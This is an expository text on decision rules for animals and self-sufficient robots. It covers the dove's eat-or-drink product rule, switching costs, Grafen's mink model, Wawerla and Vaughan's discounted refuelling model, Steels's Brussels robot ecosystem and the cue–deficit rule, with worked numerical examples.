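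In general, the choice depends on the slope of the cost curve, which is how much one more unit of deficit would add to the cost rate. For each activity, the dove should multiply that slope by the gain rate, then choose the activity with the larger result. A linear cost has a constant slope, so the deficits don't affect the choice. A squared cost has a slope proportional to the deficit, which gives the simple product of deficit and gain rate. If the cost were the cube of each deficit, the dove at (30, 50) would compare 2 × 30² = 1,800 with 1 × 50² = 2,500 and start by drinking. The square may have been chosen for convenience, but a different curve can reverse the prediction.

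The rule also assumes that the harms of hunger and thirst add up. If thirst makes hunger more dangerous, as it may near the lethal boundary, the cost function needs a further term such as x1·x2. The slope for hunger then also depends on thirst, so the dove can't decide whether to eat by using a product that includes its hunger but not its thirst.

Another complication is easier to deal with. Dry grain makes a dove thirstier, so eating changes both deficits. Take the dove described earlier, for which a minute of eating lowers the energy deficit by 2 and raises the water deficit by 0.5, while a minute of drinking lowers the water deficit by 6 and raises the energy deficit by 0.5. Compared with a minute of drinking, a minute of eating leaves it 2.5 units better off for energy and 6.5 units worse off for water. With equal K's, it should eat when

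2.5 × hunger > 6.5 × thirst

and the swapping argument goes through as before. That dove started at (40, 20) by eating for ten minutes. Since 2.5 × 40 is 100 and 6.5 × 20 is 130, it ought to have started with the water if both had been within reach.

### The cost of changing

On the switching line, the best policy is to alternate endlessly between eating and drinking, because any bout of eating, however short, takes the dove slightly off the line, and it should then switch at once. But real animals eat and drink in bouts. The policy leaves out the cost of changing from one activity to another, which Larkin and McFarland addressed in a 1978 paper. A dove has to walk from the grain to the water, and it gains nothing while it walks.

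Suppose the grain and the water are one minute apart, the dove starts at the grain, and everything else in the example stays the same. If the dove tries to follow the line closely, it eats for 2.5 minutes and then alternates four minutes of drinking with one minute of eating, walking each time. This costs roughly 100,000. If it eats to satiety, walks once and drinks to satiety, the cost is 86,167.

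A few long bouts are better than either. If the dove eats for 9 minutes, walks to the water, drinks for 50 minutes, walks back and eats for the last 6 minutes, the total is 78,655. Splitting the drinking into two bouts as well lowers the total by only about another 1%. When the dove first leaves the grain, its product for eating has fallen to 24 while its product for drinking is still 50, so it has gone well past the line before switching. A rule that accounts for the walk therefore needs a margin, so that the animal switches only when the other activity's product is larger by enough to justify the walk.

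Changing between eating and drinking can have costs other than time, such as a fixed risk from hawks that the dove might face when crossing open ground. Longer bouts mean fewer crossings, but they take the dove further from the line. The extra cost per minute of straying from the line grows with the square of the length of the eating-and-drinking cycle, while the cost per minute of crossing is inversely proportional to that length. The cycle length that minimises the total cost is therefore proportional to the cube root of the cost of a crossing. If each crossing becomes eight times as dangerous, the bouts only double in length.

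Even a tiny cost of changing between eating and drinking can produce long bouts of each. In the worked example, a fixed cost of about 10.7 per change makes a ten-minute cycle best, with two minutes of eating and eight of drinking. A dove at (25, 50) incurs that much cost from its deficits in about a fifth of a second. So we can infer very little about how costly an animal finds changing over from the fact that it eats and drinks in long bouts.

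An animal doesn't have to calculate its margin, because natural selection could adjust how strongly the two nerve cells in Ludlow's network inhibit each other, so that the delay before switching suits a typical walk between food and water. Bryson, in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, suggests that hormones do a similar job. Chemical signalling is the oldest way living things select actions, and Bryson argues that higher animals have kept it because it helps prevent dithering between high-level goals. A chemical state lasts longer than the electrical signals that control the details of movement, so an animal that has begun to feed can stay in a feeding state for a while even as its hunger falls.

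This is a plausible use for slow chemistry, but the delay can be too long. A dove whose feeding state outlasted its hunger by an hour would incur more cost from thirst than it saved on walking, so the delay has to last only long enough to justify the journey.

### Grafen's model without internal states

In *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour* (2002), the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen modelled the same kind of behaviour without using deficits. He had in mind animal welfare experiments, in which researchers try to find out what captive animals want by seeing what they will work for. Cooper and Mason, for example, had given farmed mink access to several compartments through doors, and had weighted the doors to make entry harder.

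Researchers had borrowed the economist's model of a shopper for such experiments, treating the weight on a door as a price. Grafen objected that the mink pushes the door once per visit, however long it stays, so the weight is more like an entry fee. A mink also has no fixed total of door-pushing to match a shopper's fixed budget. These differences matter when researchers use the analogy to calculate how much worse off the mink is when a door gets heavier.

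Grafen had several reasons not to use McFarland and Houston's state space. Hunger can be measured reasonably clearly by how much the animal would eat now if it could eat freely, but a deficit of play or sleep is much harder to define. In a debate about whether mink need to swim, a model built on deficits would favour needs that scientists already know how to measure. Experimenters also often have no information about internal states. Finally, McFarland and Houston's models usually begin by assuming what the animal is maximizing, whereas Grafen wanted to infer this from its choices.

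In Grafen's model, the animal repeats a sequence of activities indefinitely. Each bout of an activity produces a benefit that depends on the bout's length, and each gap between bouts produces another benefit, usually negative, that depends on the gap's length. For feeding, the stomach empties during the gap. The benefit rate of an activity is the sum of the benefits from all its bouts and gaps, divided by the length of the whole cycle. The animal's utility rate is some function of all these benefit rates, and the animal chooses the sequence and durations that maximize its utility rate.

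When the bouts have their best durations, moving a little time from one bout to the next gains nothing. If a mink feeds and then drinks, the value of feeding slightly longer, including the value of a shorter gap before the next meal, must equal the value of drinking slightly longer, including the value of a shorter gap since the last drink. This condition is Grafen's counterpart to McFarland's switching line, but it balances the lengths of the mink's bouts rather than the dove's present deficits.

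Grafen worked out an imaginary case in which a mink divides its time among feeding, drinking and resting. The mink prefers to rest half the time and to run a small surplus of food and water. It gets nothing for a short period at the start of each feeding bout, then eats with diminishing returns. When its requirements are low, the mink can satisfy all three preferences completely with time to spare. Its best policy is then to feed inefficiently, because efficient feeding would leave it with too much food or too much rest. Once the requirements pass a certain point, time becomes scarce, and the mink has to feed efficiently and rests less than half the time.

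This "deliberate inefficiency", as Grafen calls it, does not occur in the quadratic model, where every minute with a deficit adds to the cost and nothing else is worth doing. The dove therefore works as fast as it can until both deficits are zero. An animal that eats slowly because it has nothing better to do could be mistaken for a poor optimizer.

Grafen then added the weighted doors. As both doors got heavier, all bouts got longer, because a longer cycle means fewer openings per hour. When only the drinking door got heavier and the mink had to feed, drink and rest in a fixed order, all three kinds of bout still got longer, because the mink opened each door once per cycle and only the sum of the two costs mattered. Without the fixed order, a heavier drinking door made the mink drink less often but for longer each time. In a cycle with 12 bouts to divide between feeding and drinking, it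 gave six to each when the doors were equally heavy and fewer to drinking as that door got heavier.

Cooper and Mason's real mink behaved broadly in this way, according to Grafen, but this doesn't favour his model over McFarland's. A heavy door adds a cost of changing activity, and Sibly and McFarland's rule also predicts longer bouts when such a cost is included. To separate the two approaches, an experimenter would have to disturb the animal, for example by locking the water door for three hours. A model with a water deficit can predict how much longer the mink will drink when the door opens. Grafen's solution is a cycle that repeats for ever, so it describes a mink that has settled into a routine but not how the mink recovers from a disturbance. His model also assigns the same loss to an hour without food after a huge meal as after a snack.

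Grafen says the model's main limitation is that it lacks an internal state, and accepts that researchers may eventually need something more complex. For McFarland's refuelling robots, there is little reason to leave the state out, because anyone can measure a battery's charge and the difficulty with play and sleep doesn't arise.

### What the animal has to compute

A researcher calculates the figure of 73,250 for the best policy by adding up the cost of every moment until both deficits are gone. The dove does not represent this total. It only has to compare two products at each moment, 60 with 50 and a minute later 56 with 50, and the larger one determines what it does. It doesn't need to predict its future deficits, imagine the alternatives or know that it is minimizing anything.

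The dove doesn't need separate values for K and r either. If natural selection has made its nerve cells respond more strongly to each unit of thirst than to each unit of hunger, that difference in sensitivity can serve as K. Cue strength can serve as r, which gives the cue–deficit rule that Spier and McFarland later tested.

The rule requires much less computation than dynamic programming, another standard method for finding the best behaviour. Dynamic programming starts at the end of the period, works out the best action in every possible state there, and then steps backwards to the present. This requires a known end point and a model of how the world will change until then. It is hard to believe that a dove does this every time it pauses while feeding, but a biologist can still use the method to find out what the dove should do.

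The shortcut works because the gain rates in the example stay the same. Swapping a minute of eating with a minute of drinking makes sense only if the food and water will still be there after the swap. Suppose the pond becomes inaccessible after 50 minutes. A dove that can foresee this should drink for the whole 50 minutes and eat afterwards. A dove that follows the rule eats for 2.5 minutes and then divides its time between eating and drinking, so it has drunk for only 38 minutes when it loses access to the pond, and it is left with a thirst of 12 that it can't reduce.

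Foresight would solve this problem, but an animal may not need it. If water becomes unavailable at the same time every day, say because doves can't safely visit a pond after dark, an internal clock that strengthens the tendency to drink in the late afternoon would get the dove to the pond in time. The dove would still be comparing two numbers and choosing the larger.

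## Refuelling against work: the basic cycle and the robots that ran it

A dove reduces one of its deficits whether it eats or drinks, but a working robot's job uses up the energy that refuelling provides. The robot has to work, find fuel and refuel repeatedly for as long as it is in service. McFarland and Spier called this a basic cycle.

The cycle exists only because fuel tanks are finite. Wawerla points out that Toda set no limit on how much fungus his ore-mining Fungus Eater could store. It could gather all the fungus on the planet and then mine until its store ran out, so it would only ever have to make one decision. A robot with a limited tank has to decide in every cycle when to stop working and when to stop refuelling.

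### The energy account of one round

Wawerla and Vaughan simulated a robot modelled roughly on the Chatterbox, a small wheeled machine built at their university. The simulated robot draws 2 amps while driving and 4 amps while working, and it charges at 2 amps. The drive between the charger and the work site takes about 85 seconds each way.

A round breaks even when the charge taken in covers the work and both journeys:

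charging current × charging time = work current × work time + driving current × 2 × travel time

The two journeys use 2 × 2 × 85 = 340 amp-seconds, which takes 170 seconds to charge. If the robot leaves the charger any earlier, it can't do any work and still get back. Each second of work requires two more seconds of charging. A ten-minute shift therefore requires almost 23 minutes at the charger, and the whole round lasts nearly 36 minutes. The robot works for 28% of that time.

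The robot spends a larger share of the round working when rounds are longer, because it makes the same two journeys for a longer shift. That share always stays below a third, since the robot charges for at least two seconds for every second it works. The battery holds 2.8 amp-hours and takes 84 minutes to fill. If the robot charges fully each time, it works for 32% of the round.

Suppose this robot collects cans, and enough appear to keep it busy 30% of the time. If it charges for 37 minutes in each round, it just keeps up. If it charges for 23 minutes, it never runs flat, but the cans pile up a little more every day. If the cans require 35% of its time, no charging schedule lets it keep up, and the owner needs a faster charger or a second robot.

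A robot has more time to catch up on work than to recharge. *Embodied Cognitive Science* recommends judging self-sufficiency over a whole day, because cans accumulate faster in the daytime, when people are about. A backlog at noon doesn't matter if the robot clears it overnight, but a robot that ends the day with a backlog will probably add to it the next day. If the battery is empty at noon and the robot is away from the charger, a good average for the day doesn't help, because the robot can't get back to recharge.

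Having to search for fuel makes this worse. Suppose a search usually takes two minutes but takes ten minutes one time in twenty. A robot that starts each search with enough fuel for five minutes will last about twenty searches on average, even if it takes in far more energy than it uses. It needs to keep a reserve for the long searches, which it can't use for work.

### Lamps that competed for the current

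In the mid-1990s, Luc Steels's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built an arena in which robots had to work for their energy. In *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, Steels credits McFarland with defining the experiment's biological background and motivation. Steels later wrote in the magazine Cabinet that he and McFarland wanted to revive the experiments of the British cyberneticist Grey Walter. In 1949, Walter and his technician built two electronic "tortoises" that steered towards light and parked in a hutch to recharge. Steels and McFarland added competition for energy and the need to work.

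The Brussels arena contained a charging station, some obstacles and several boxes with lamps inside. The station had two disks mounted on poles, and each robot had one charging rod sticking out at the top and another at the bottom. When a robot drove between the disks, its rods touched them and its batteries started to charge.

The lamps drew on the same energy supply as the station. When all of them were fully lit, they left too little energy for a robot to recharge. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly recovered. Steels (1995), in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems*, calls the lamps parasites that regrow. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* describes dimming them as a "working task which is paid in energy".

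The Brussels arena was more like a dove's life than like an office, because a robot that neglected its work found no energy at the charging station, whereas an office robot can neglect the cans and still recharge. Since fuel depended on work, the two no longer had to be accounted for separately, and nobody had to program the robots with a value for dimming a lamp.

### How the robots switched from work to charging

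Steels's robots ran all their behaviours at once, including moving forward, avoiding obstacles and turning towards light. Each behaviour added its own influence to the speeds of the left and right wheels, and the robots had no mechanism for picking one activity and shutting out the rest.

The charging station carried a blue light and the boxes gave off yellow light. A robot's attraction to blue grew with its energy deficit. Its attraction to yellow grew when it needed energy and the station had little available, and weakened as the robot dimmed the lamps in the boxes. If the robot could see both lights, it tended to go towards the one that attracted it more at that moment.

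McFarland and Sibly's argument about the dove's single beak applies to a robot's wheels, because the robot can't drive to the station and to a box at the same time. The influences add up at the motors, and an observer sees the result as a choice, but the robot doesn't require a separate step to select one need over the other.

Yellow light drew the robot towards the box until they collided. The collision made the robot back away, and then the light drew it in again. This continued until the lamp was too dim to attract the robot, so a brighter lamp received more knocks. The program contained no instruction to attack a lamp either, and it did not set the number of knocks.

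Physics also determined when refuelling ended. Current flowing into the battery cancelled the robot's constant tendency to move forward, so it stayed put. As the battery filled, it drew less current, until the forward tendency took over and the robot drove off. The robot also left if the lamps recovered while it was charging, which meant it was time to go back to work, because the recovered lamps left less current for the station. This arrangement is simple and robust, but it gives no reason to think that the robot left at the best moment.

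Steels reports that the complete ecosystem worked with physical, Lego-based prototypes, and that a tougher version able to run for days was under construction. His team had also given the robots ways to communicate, so that one could leave the station when another sent a request.

Steels writes that the system worked with one robot as well as with two, but also that the experiment was set up so that one robot could not survive alone. Both statements can be true if they refer to different settings. According to his account in Cabinet, the experimenters could adjust how much energy the lamps consumed and how quickly they recovered, and so how much work the robots had to do to survive.

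### Two equal robots and an unequal division of work

With two robots, one could charge while the other knocked down lamps. When the working robot ran low on energy, it drove to the station and pushed the other one out. Nobody could set the timing in advance, because batteries vary and change with age. Instead, each robot measured how much energy it found while charging, then worked harder in the next round if there was too little and a bit less if there was plenty left over.

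At first the robots settled into roughly equal turns that were close to the best possible for the conditions in the arena. Then one began to do much less. The other was soon pushing boxes for twice as long and was close to running out of energy, though both had started with the same hardware and software.

Steels traces this to each robot's dependence on the other's work for energy. An example with invented numbers shows how this makes a difference between them grow. Suppose each robot needs the other to push boxes for ten minutes a round, and cuts its own pushing by half of any surplus or raises it by half of any shortage. By chance, robot A pushes for 9 minutes and robot B for 11. A gets one minute's worth more energy than it needs and cuts its work to 8.5 minutes. B gets one minute's worth too little and raises its work to 11.5. The next round gives 7.75 and 12.25, and the one after that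 about 6.6 and 13.4. B now works about twice as long as A, although the total is still 20 minutes.

If these corrections continued, A would eventually stop working. In Brussels the division settled at about two to one, so something else must have stopped the drift, perhaps the limit on how hard an exhausted robot could work. The calculation still shows why each robot's sensible correction made things worse. Each adjusted its work to reduce its own shortage, without taking into account the burden on the other.

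### Robots that learned, and a robot that was to hunt

The Brussels robots adjusted how much they worked, but Steels's group had supplied the behaviours. Andreas Birk, who worked in the same laboratory, wanted robots to learn more of the cycle. Wawerla and Vaughan summarise a 1996 paper of his in which robots in a closed ecosystem learned to value their own survivability and to choose between recharging and fighting off competitors. Wawerla and Vaughan do not say whether the robots were physical or simulated.

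Wawerla considers trial and error an unsuitable way for a robot to learn when to refuel within its own lifetime, because a robot that runs out of power cannot recharge itself and try again. In a laboratory, a person can carry the robot to the charger, but then it is not self-sufficient while it learns.

Birk (1998), in *Robot Learning and Self-Sufficiency*, gave a physical robot two kinds of feedback from its energy level. One measured the robot's efficiency over whole cycles of work and recovery. The other tracked short-term changes in energy consumption. Birk argued that this fast signal, which he compared to pain, was necessary for emergencies and for learning most basic behaviours. A robot pushing against a wall, for example, needs feedback before the cycle ends. With both signals, Birk's robot learned to avoid obstacles and to recharge by steering towards light.

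Steels (1996), in *Discovering the competitors*, also studied a robot that had to discover that it could stay viable only by fighting the lamps. The robot operated in an ecosystem modelled on the physical one. Its control program varied, and a selection mechanism tested the variations. Learning to fight the lamps is harder than learning to recharge, because knocking on a box brings no immediate energy, only more at the station later.

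In all these arenas, people supplied the electricity. The SlugBot project, on which McFarland worked with Kelly, Holland and Scull, aimed to build a robot that would hunt slugs on farmland and take them to a station that would ferment them and turn the gas into electricity for the robot. The project built a machine to catch slugs, but running it on them remained a plan.

SlugBot's search for fuel was also meant to be its work, because slugs are pests that a farmer would pay to get rid of. The robot therefore doesn't have to choose between hunting for fuel and doing its job, but it still has to decide when to stop hunting and take its catch to the station. The energy requirement is also much stricter than in Brussels. Ieropoulos requires a robot to collect enough energy from its environment for tasks that need more than it had at the start of its mission. Even if SlugBot caught slugs well,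 the electricity from each one would have to cover the search for it and a share of the trip to the station, after all the losses in fermentation.

### Fixed thresholds

Most robots use a simpler rule and go to the charger when the battery falls below a fixed level. Wawerla and Vaughan describe this as standard in the research literature and in commercial robots. Some robots use the time since the last charge instead, which is easier to implement but less accurate, because the battery may have drained faster or slower than expected.

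A fixed refuelling threshold is a poor fit for a robot that works in many places, because a threshold high enough for the most distant site is too high for a site next to the charger. In earlier work on a surveying task, Wawerla and Vaughan found that an adaptive threshold produced more work per hour than a fixed one. Choosing when to refuel by maximizing the rate of work did much better than both.

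That method gives an hour of work the same value whenever the robot does it, whereas in Wawerla and Vaughan's 2008 model, work is worth less the later it is done. Their model covers how long the robot should charge, as well as whether it should return to charge or let its battery run out.

### When to stop working

If t is measured in seconds, a second of work done at time t is worth β^t, where β is the discount factor. Work loses half its value in 23 seconds at β = 0.97 and in 38.5 minutes at β = 0.9997.

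Two ratios describe the robot's energy use:

- k1 is the charging rate divided by the rate at which work uses energy.
- k2 is the rate at which driving uses energy divided by the same working rate.

For the simulated Chatterbox, both are 0.5. If the robot refuels for τr seconds and each journey takes τd seconds, the time left for work is

τw = k1·τr − 2·k2·τd

and a full round lasts T = τr + 2τd + τw.

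It makes sense for the robot to leave work only when its energy has fallen to exactly what it needs to get back, or to zero. A higher threshold would delay work it could do now, and a threshold between those two would leave it stranded with unused charge.

The discount factor doesn't move either threshold, but it determines which one is better. A robot that starts with an empty battery at the charger earns, in its first shift,

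R = β^(τr + τd) × (1 − β^τw) / (−ln β)

The first factor is the delay before work begins, and the rest is the value of τw seconds of steadily declining work. If the robot then gives up the journey back, the fuel saved buys k2·τd more seconds of work, worth

B = β^(τr + τd + τw) × (1 − β^(k2·τd)) / (−ln β)

The robot should work until its battery is flat if this bonus is at least as large as the value of all later shifts, R × β^T / (1 − β^T).

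Making this comparison once is enough, because after a full round all future rewards have shrunk by the same factor, β^T, and their proportions are unchanged. If returning to refuel is best after the first shift, it is best after every later one. Unless something else changes, it is therefore never optimal under the model to refuel for ten rounds and then work until the energy runs out.

With one charger at a constant distance, the best recharging threshold for a robot that returns is fixed. For the Chatterbox, it is 170 amp-seconds, or 1.7% of the battery. If the owner sets it at 20% instead, the robot has to build up an extra reserve once, which it can then carry unused from round to round. Building that reserve takes about 15 minutes of charging. For a robot that starts empty at β = 0.9997, this one-time delay reduces the value of everything it earns by 24%.

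A robot still needs some reserve energy when journey times vary. The simulated robot's travel time varied by up to 6 seconds, so Wawerla and Vaughan gave it a little spare energy to keep it from getting stuck. The right size for the reserve depends on how uncertain the journey is, and a round figure like 20% does not reflect that uncertainty.

### How long to refuel

Wawerla and Vaughan show that charging fully at every opportunity can be a mistake, although roboticists have generally assumed that robots should do so. They start with the case of a robot that does a single job and then returns.

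Consider one more second at the charger. The robot starts work a second later, so it loses the first second of its shift. It also ends a second later than it would have, and the extra charge lets it work for another k1 seconds after that. It therefore gives up one second at the start of the shift and gains 1 + k1 seconds at the end. The exchange stops being worthwhile when

(1 + k1) × β^τw = 1

so the robot should charge until work at the end of its shift would be worth 1/(1 + k1) as much as work at the start. For k1 = 0.5, that is two thirds. The best refuelling time is then

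τr = (log_β(1/(1 + k1)) + 2·k2·τd) / k1

where log_β is the logarithm to base β. The first term in the brackets is the length of the shift, which doesn't depend on the distance. The second pays for the two journeys.

With k1 = k2 = 0.5, β = 0.97 and journeys of 30 seconds each way, the best shift lasts 13.3 seconds. The two journeys together use as much energy as 30 seconds of work, so the robot needs enough charge for 43.3 seconds of work. It charges half as fast as work uses energy, so charging takes 86.6 seconds.

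Wawerla and Vaughan give a travel time of 85 seconds for this 86.6, but their formula gives 196.6 for 85 seconds. The travel time appears to be an error, since 86.6 fits a journey of 30 seconds. The formula itself is sound, and they apply it correctly to 85-second journeys elsewhere in the paper. At β = 0.9997, it gives 2,872.7 seconds of charging for a single job, close to the 2,880 seconds that produced the best result in their simulation.

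Charging for those 48 minutes fills only 57% of the Chatterbox's battery. If the robot charged for the full 84 minutes, it could work for longer, but it would start so late that the job would be worth 19% less. A full charge is best for a single job only if β is above about 0.99983, which means that work takes more than about 70 minutes to lose half its value.

A robot that returns to work again and again should charge for even less time, because a long charge delays every later shift as well. Its total reward is

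R / (1 − β^T)

where both R and T depend on the refuelling time. Wawerla and Vaughan found no neat formula for the best value, but a robot can simply try them all. The Chatterbox's fuel gauge distinguishes fewer than 3,000 levels, so a complete search takes fewer than 3,000 calculations.

For the same robot at β = 0.9997, the best charging time in the model is 1,219 seconds, or about 20 minutes. In simulated runs of nearly 14 hours each, it was 1,170 seconds. This 4% difference in charging time changes the reward by less than 0.1% according to the model, so an owner doesn't need to find the exact optimum. However, 20 minutes fills only 24% of the battery, and filling it completely each time cuts the total reward by 45%.

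This happens even though the fully charged robot works for a larger share of its time, 32% against 27%. It does more work in the long run, but too much of it comes late. If the owner didn't discount later work, the robot should fill its battery every time. Short charges are therefore better only if the owner is impatient or something else has the same effect.

The model assumes a constant charging rate, but Wawerla and Vaughan note that the rate can depend on how full a battery already is. Many batteries charge more slowly near the end, so a robot using one gains less by staying until it is full. This may strengthen the case for leaving earlier.

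### The same robot under two discount factors

The table shows how much the choice between returning and running dry depends on β when journeys take 30 seconds. Both robots have k1 = k2 = 0.5, and each refuels for the time that is best for a single job at its discount factor. The last two rows give total rewards as multiples of R, the first shift's reward.

| | β = 0.97 | β = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|
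| Time for work to lose half its value | 23 seconds | 38.5 minutes |
| Refuelling time | 86.6 seconds | 46 minutes |
| Length of a shift | 13.3 seconds | 22.5 minutes |
| Length of a full round | 160 seconds | 70 minutes |
| Reward for returning every time | 1.01 | 1.40 |
| Reward for working until the battery is dead | 1.73 | 1.01 |

In both cases, the fuel for the drive back could instead power 15 seconds of work. At β = 0.97, this more than doubles the length of the shift and, even after discounting, adds 73% to the reward. The later shifts together add only 1%, because by the time the robot could start a second shift, work would be worth less than a hundredth of what it was worth at the start of the first. At β = 0.9997, the extra 15 seconds add less than 1% to the reward from a shift of over 22 minutes, whereas the later shifts add 40%.

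The comparison is slightly unfair because a robot could choose a different refuelling time for each plan. Allowing this makes the difference larger in both cases. At β = 0.97, a robot that will run flat needs fuel for only one journey, so it can leave the charger after 56.6 seconds and earn 2.49, while returning still earns about 1.01. At β = 0.9997, a robot that will return does best by charging for only about 12 minutes and earns 1.84, while running flat still earns 1.01.

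Wawerla and Vaughan tested the switch in simulation, with 85-second journeys and discount factors from 0.985 to 0.9999. Their theory predicts the switch at β = 0.9979, where work loses half its value in five and a half minutes. The simulated rewards crossed close to that point, with the robot that worked until it ran out of energy earning more below it and the robot that kept returning to refuel earning more above it.

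A patient owner can also have reason to use a low β. If the robot faces the same risk of destruction every second, its chance of surviving until time t shrinks in the same way as β^t, and the two factors multiply. Suppose the owner values work equally whenever the robot does it, but half of all robots sent to the site are lost within five and a half minutes. The calculation is then the same as at β = 0.9979. In a more dangerous place, the robot should spend its return fuel on work because it probably wouldn't survive to work later shifts.

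A robot that returns to its charger and one that sacrifices itself can have the same battery, wheels and program for comparing rewards, and differ only in the value of β. Returning to the charger is therefore weak evidence of a separate drive for self-preservation, since it may just be the best way to get more work done. Birk's 1996 robots, however, used survivability itself as their measure of value, so lowering the value of later work would give them no reason to let their batteries run out.

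The model also leaves out the price of the robot. At β = 0.97, running flat beats returning to the charger by 0.72 times the reward from the first shift, which lasts only 13 seconds. If losing the robot would cost the owner more than that difference is worth, the robot should return. It should run flat only if it is very cheap or the work is extremely valuable.

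## Two needs at once: the two-resource problem and the cue–deficit rule

In the two-resource problem, both needs are vital. A dove that drinks but never eats will die, whereas a robot that neglects its cans can still drive. The agent has two internal variables, such as energy and water, that constantly run down, and it dies as soon as either reaches its lethal limit. Each variable has its own resource, the two resources are in different places, and the agent can consume only one at a time.

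Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave this problem to a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Red balls counted as food and green balls as drink. The robot's energy and water deficits each rose by 0.1 every quarter of a second, and the robot died if either reached 100. If both deficits started at 20 and it consumed nothing, it had 3 minutes and 20 seconds to live. Each bite cut the matching deficit by 10 units, which built up again in 25 seconds. To hold its deficits steady, the robot needed an average of one bite of each kind every 25 seconds, and it had to do all its searching and walking in that time too.

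The two-resource problem is the smallest case that forces a trade-off between vital needs. An agent with only one vital resource and nothing else to do can consume that resource whenever it finds some. If food and water came together as soup, one activity would serve both needs. If one variable could run down harmlessly, the agent could ignore it.

### Five rules in a simulated world

Spier and McFarland's answer was the cue–deficit rule, under which the agent multiplies each activity's deficit by its cue strength and does the activity with the largest product. This is the product rule derived earlier from a quadratic cost, with cue strength in place of the rate of gain. Wawerla and Vaughan credit the two 1997 papers with showing that such a simple rule can solve a two-resource problem.

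One of those papers, *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, put the rule on real robots that chose between working and refuelling. The other, *Possibly optimal decision-making under self-sufficiency and autonomy*, used a simulated agent. According to a later review of the robotics literature, it compared the cue–deficit rule with four others:

- **Nearest resource:** consume whatever is closest.
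- **Largest deficit:** go for the resource the body lacks most, and search for it if it is out of view.
- **Look-ahead:** for each resource, predict both deficits after walking there and consuming it, square them, add them, and choose the resource with the lower total.
- **Look-ahead with a fallback:** do the same, but consume the closest resource if the chosen one is out of view.

Spier and McFarland varied how far the agent could sense and how the resources were spread. The cue–deficit rule did very well in every world they tried. Only look-ahead with a fallback beat it, and only when 20 resources were scattered and the agent could not sense far. According to the review, the graphs also show that the largest-deficit rule and plain look-ahead did poorly, while the nearest-resource rule did remarkably well.

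So a rule that ignored the body's needs did better than one that ignored the surroundings. Passing by food to search for water probably wasted more than it gained. A comparison of the two look-ahead rules suggests this, because they differ only in what the agent does when the resource it wants is out of view, and the one that takes what is at hand did far better. But the nearest-resource rule works only if resources run out or move. The balls in the Nao experiment never ran out, so a robot that always consumed the nearest one would have stayed by the food until it died of thirst.

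The word "possibly" in the second paper's title is apt, because the derivation of the product rule doesn't cover an agent that has to search and walk. The rule did better than most of its four rivals, which is good evidence that it is useful but doesn't show how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

### When a nearby cue helps and when it kills

An agent that follows the cue–deficit rule is opportunistic, meaning a strong cue nearby can lead it to serve the lesser of its two needs. In an invented world, food and water are ten minutes' walk apart and never run out. Each deficit grows by 1 unit a minute, except while the agent is eating or drinking, when the matching deficit falls by 10 units a minute. A deficit of 100 is fatal. Each resource has a cue strength of 1 when the agent is beside it and 0.1 when the agent is ten minutes away.

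The agent is beside the food, with a hunger of 40 and a thirst of 50. The product of cue and deficit is 40 for eating and only 5 for drinking, so it eats, even though it is thirstier than it is hungry. After about three and a half minutes, its hunger has fallen to a tenth of its thirst, and it leaves for the water, arriving with a thirst of 63.5.

If it had left for the water at once, it would have arrived with a thirst of 60, which is slightly better. But after drinking its fill and walking back, it would have reached the food with a hunger of 66, having waited 26 minutes to eat. Opportunism is better here because a short delay in drinking avoids a long delay in eating.

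Now suppose the thirst at the start is 88. The product for drinking is 8.8, so the agent still eats first, for about three minutes. It then sets off for the water and dies of thirst about a minute before reaching it. If it had left at once, it would have arrived alive with a thirst of 98. Distance weakens the cue and so lowers the priority of drinking, even though the longer walk makes an early start more important.

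A distant cue can also be too strong. Each visit has to last about 2.2 minutes to make up for what the agent loses on the two walks and at the other resource. If the water cue is almost as strong at the food as it is close to the water, the agent leaves the food as soon as its thirst slightly exceeds its hunger. At the water, it soon turns back for the same reason. This dithering makes the agent's deficits climb because it spends nearly all its time walking.

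The table shows what happens to an agent that starts beside the food with a hunger of 40 and a thirst of 50. The survivors' figures describe the routine they settle into.

| Cue strength from ten minutes away | Range of each deficit | Average deficit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 24 | 12.5 | survives |
| 0.5 | 12 to 34 | 23.3 | survives |
| 0.8 | 49 to 71 | 60.0 | survives |
| 0.9 | keeps rising | – | dies after 2 hours 13 minutes |
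| 1 | keeps rising | – | dies after 1 hour |

The agent survives with a distant cue of 0.8 because it leaves the food only when its hunger has fallen to 80% of its thirst. As both deficits rise, that 20% gap amounts to more units, so the visits get longer until they last the 2.2 minutes the agent needs. If the distant cue is stronger than about 0.86, the agent dies before its visits get that long. In the last row the cues are equal, so the agent chooses the larger deficit.

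The first three agents would live equally long, so survival time can't rank them. Measures of viability therefore need to include how well an agent does while alive, such as its average deficit. If the agent always ate or drank its fill before leaving, its average deficit would be 11.1, the lowest it could sustain in this world. The cue–deficit rule's average is within 12% of this when the distant cue is 0.1, but more than five times as high when the cue is 0.8.

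Averages can hide an imbalance between the needs. An agent with deficits of 30 and 30 has the same average deficit as one with deficits of 5 and 55, but the second agent is much closer to death. A quadratic cost reflects this difference because it sums the squared deficits, which gives 1,800 for the first agent and 3,050 for the second.

### Resources that are out of sight

McFarland and Spier's robots calculated cue strength from their current sensor readings. A robot that could not see a charging station therefore had an energy cue of zero and would not choose to refuel, however empty its battery was. Spier solved this with an "ambient cue", which keeps every cue slightly above zero. The later review describes the ambient cue as the robot's trust that the resource exists somewhere.

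The formula that Lewis and Cañamero used for the Nao has a similar floor:

motivation = deficit × (1 + a × cue)

Here a is the weight the robot gives to what it sees. In some of their experiments, a simulated pleasure hormone could change this weight. Suppose the robot has a hunger of 20 with a food cue of 10, and a thirst of 50 with no drink in view. If a is 0.1, its motivation is 40 for food and 50 for drink, so it looks for drink. If a is 0.2, its motivation for food is 60, so it eats first.

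When a is zero, the robot serves its largest deficit. As a increases, its choices among the things it can see approach those of the cue–deficit rule. A designer can therefore set how opportunistic the robot is by adjusting a.

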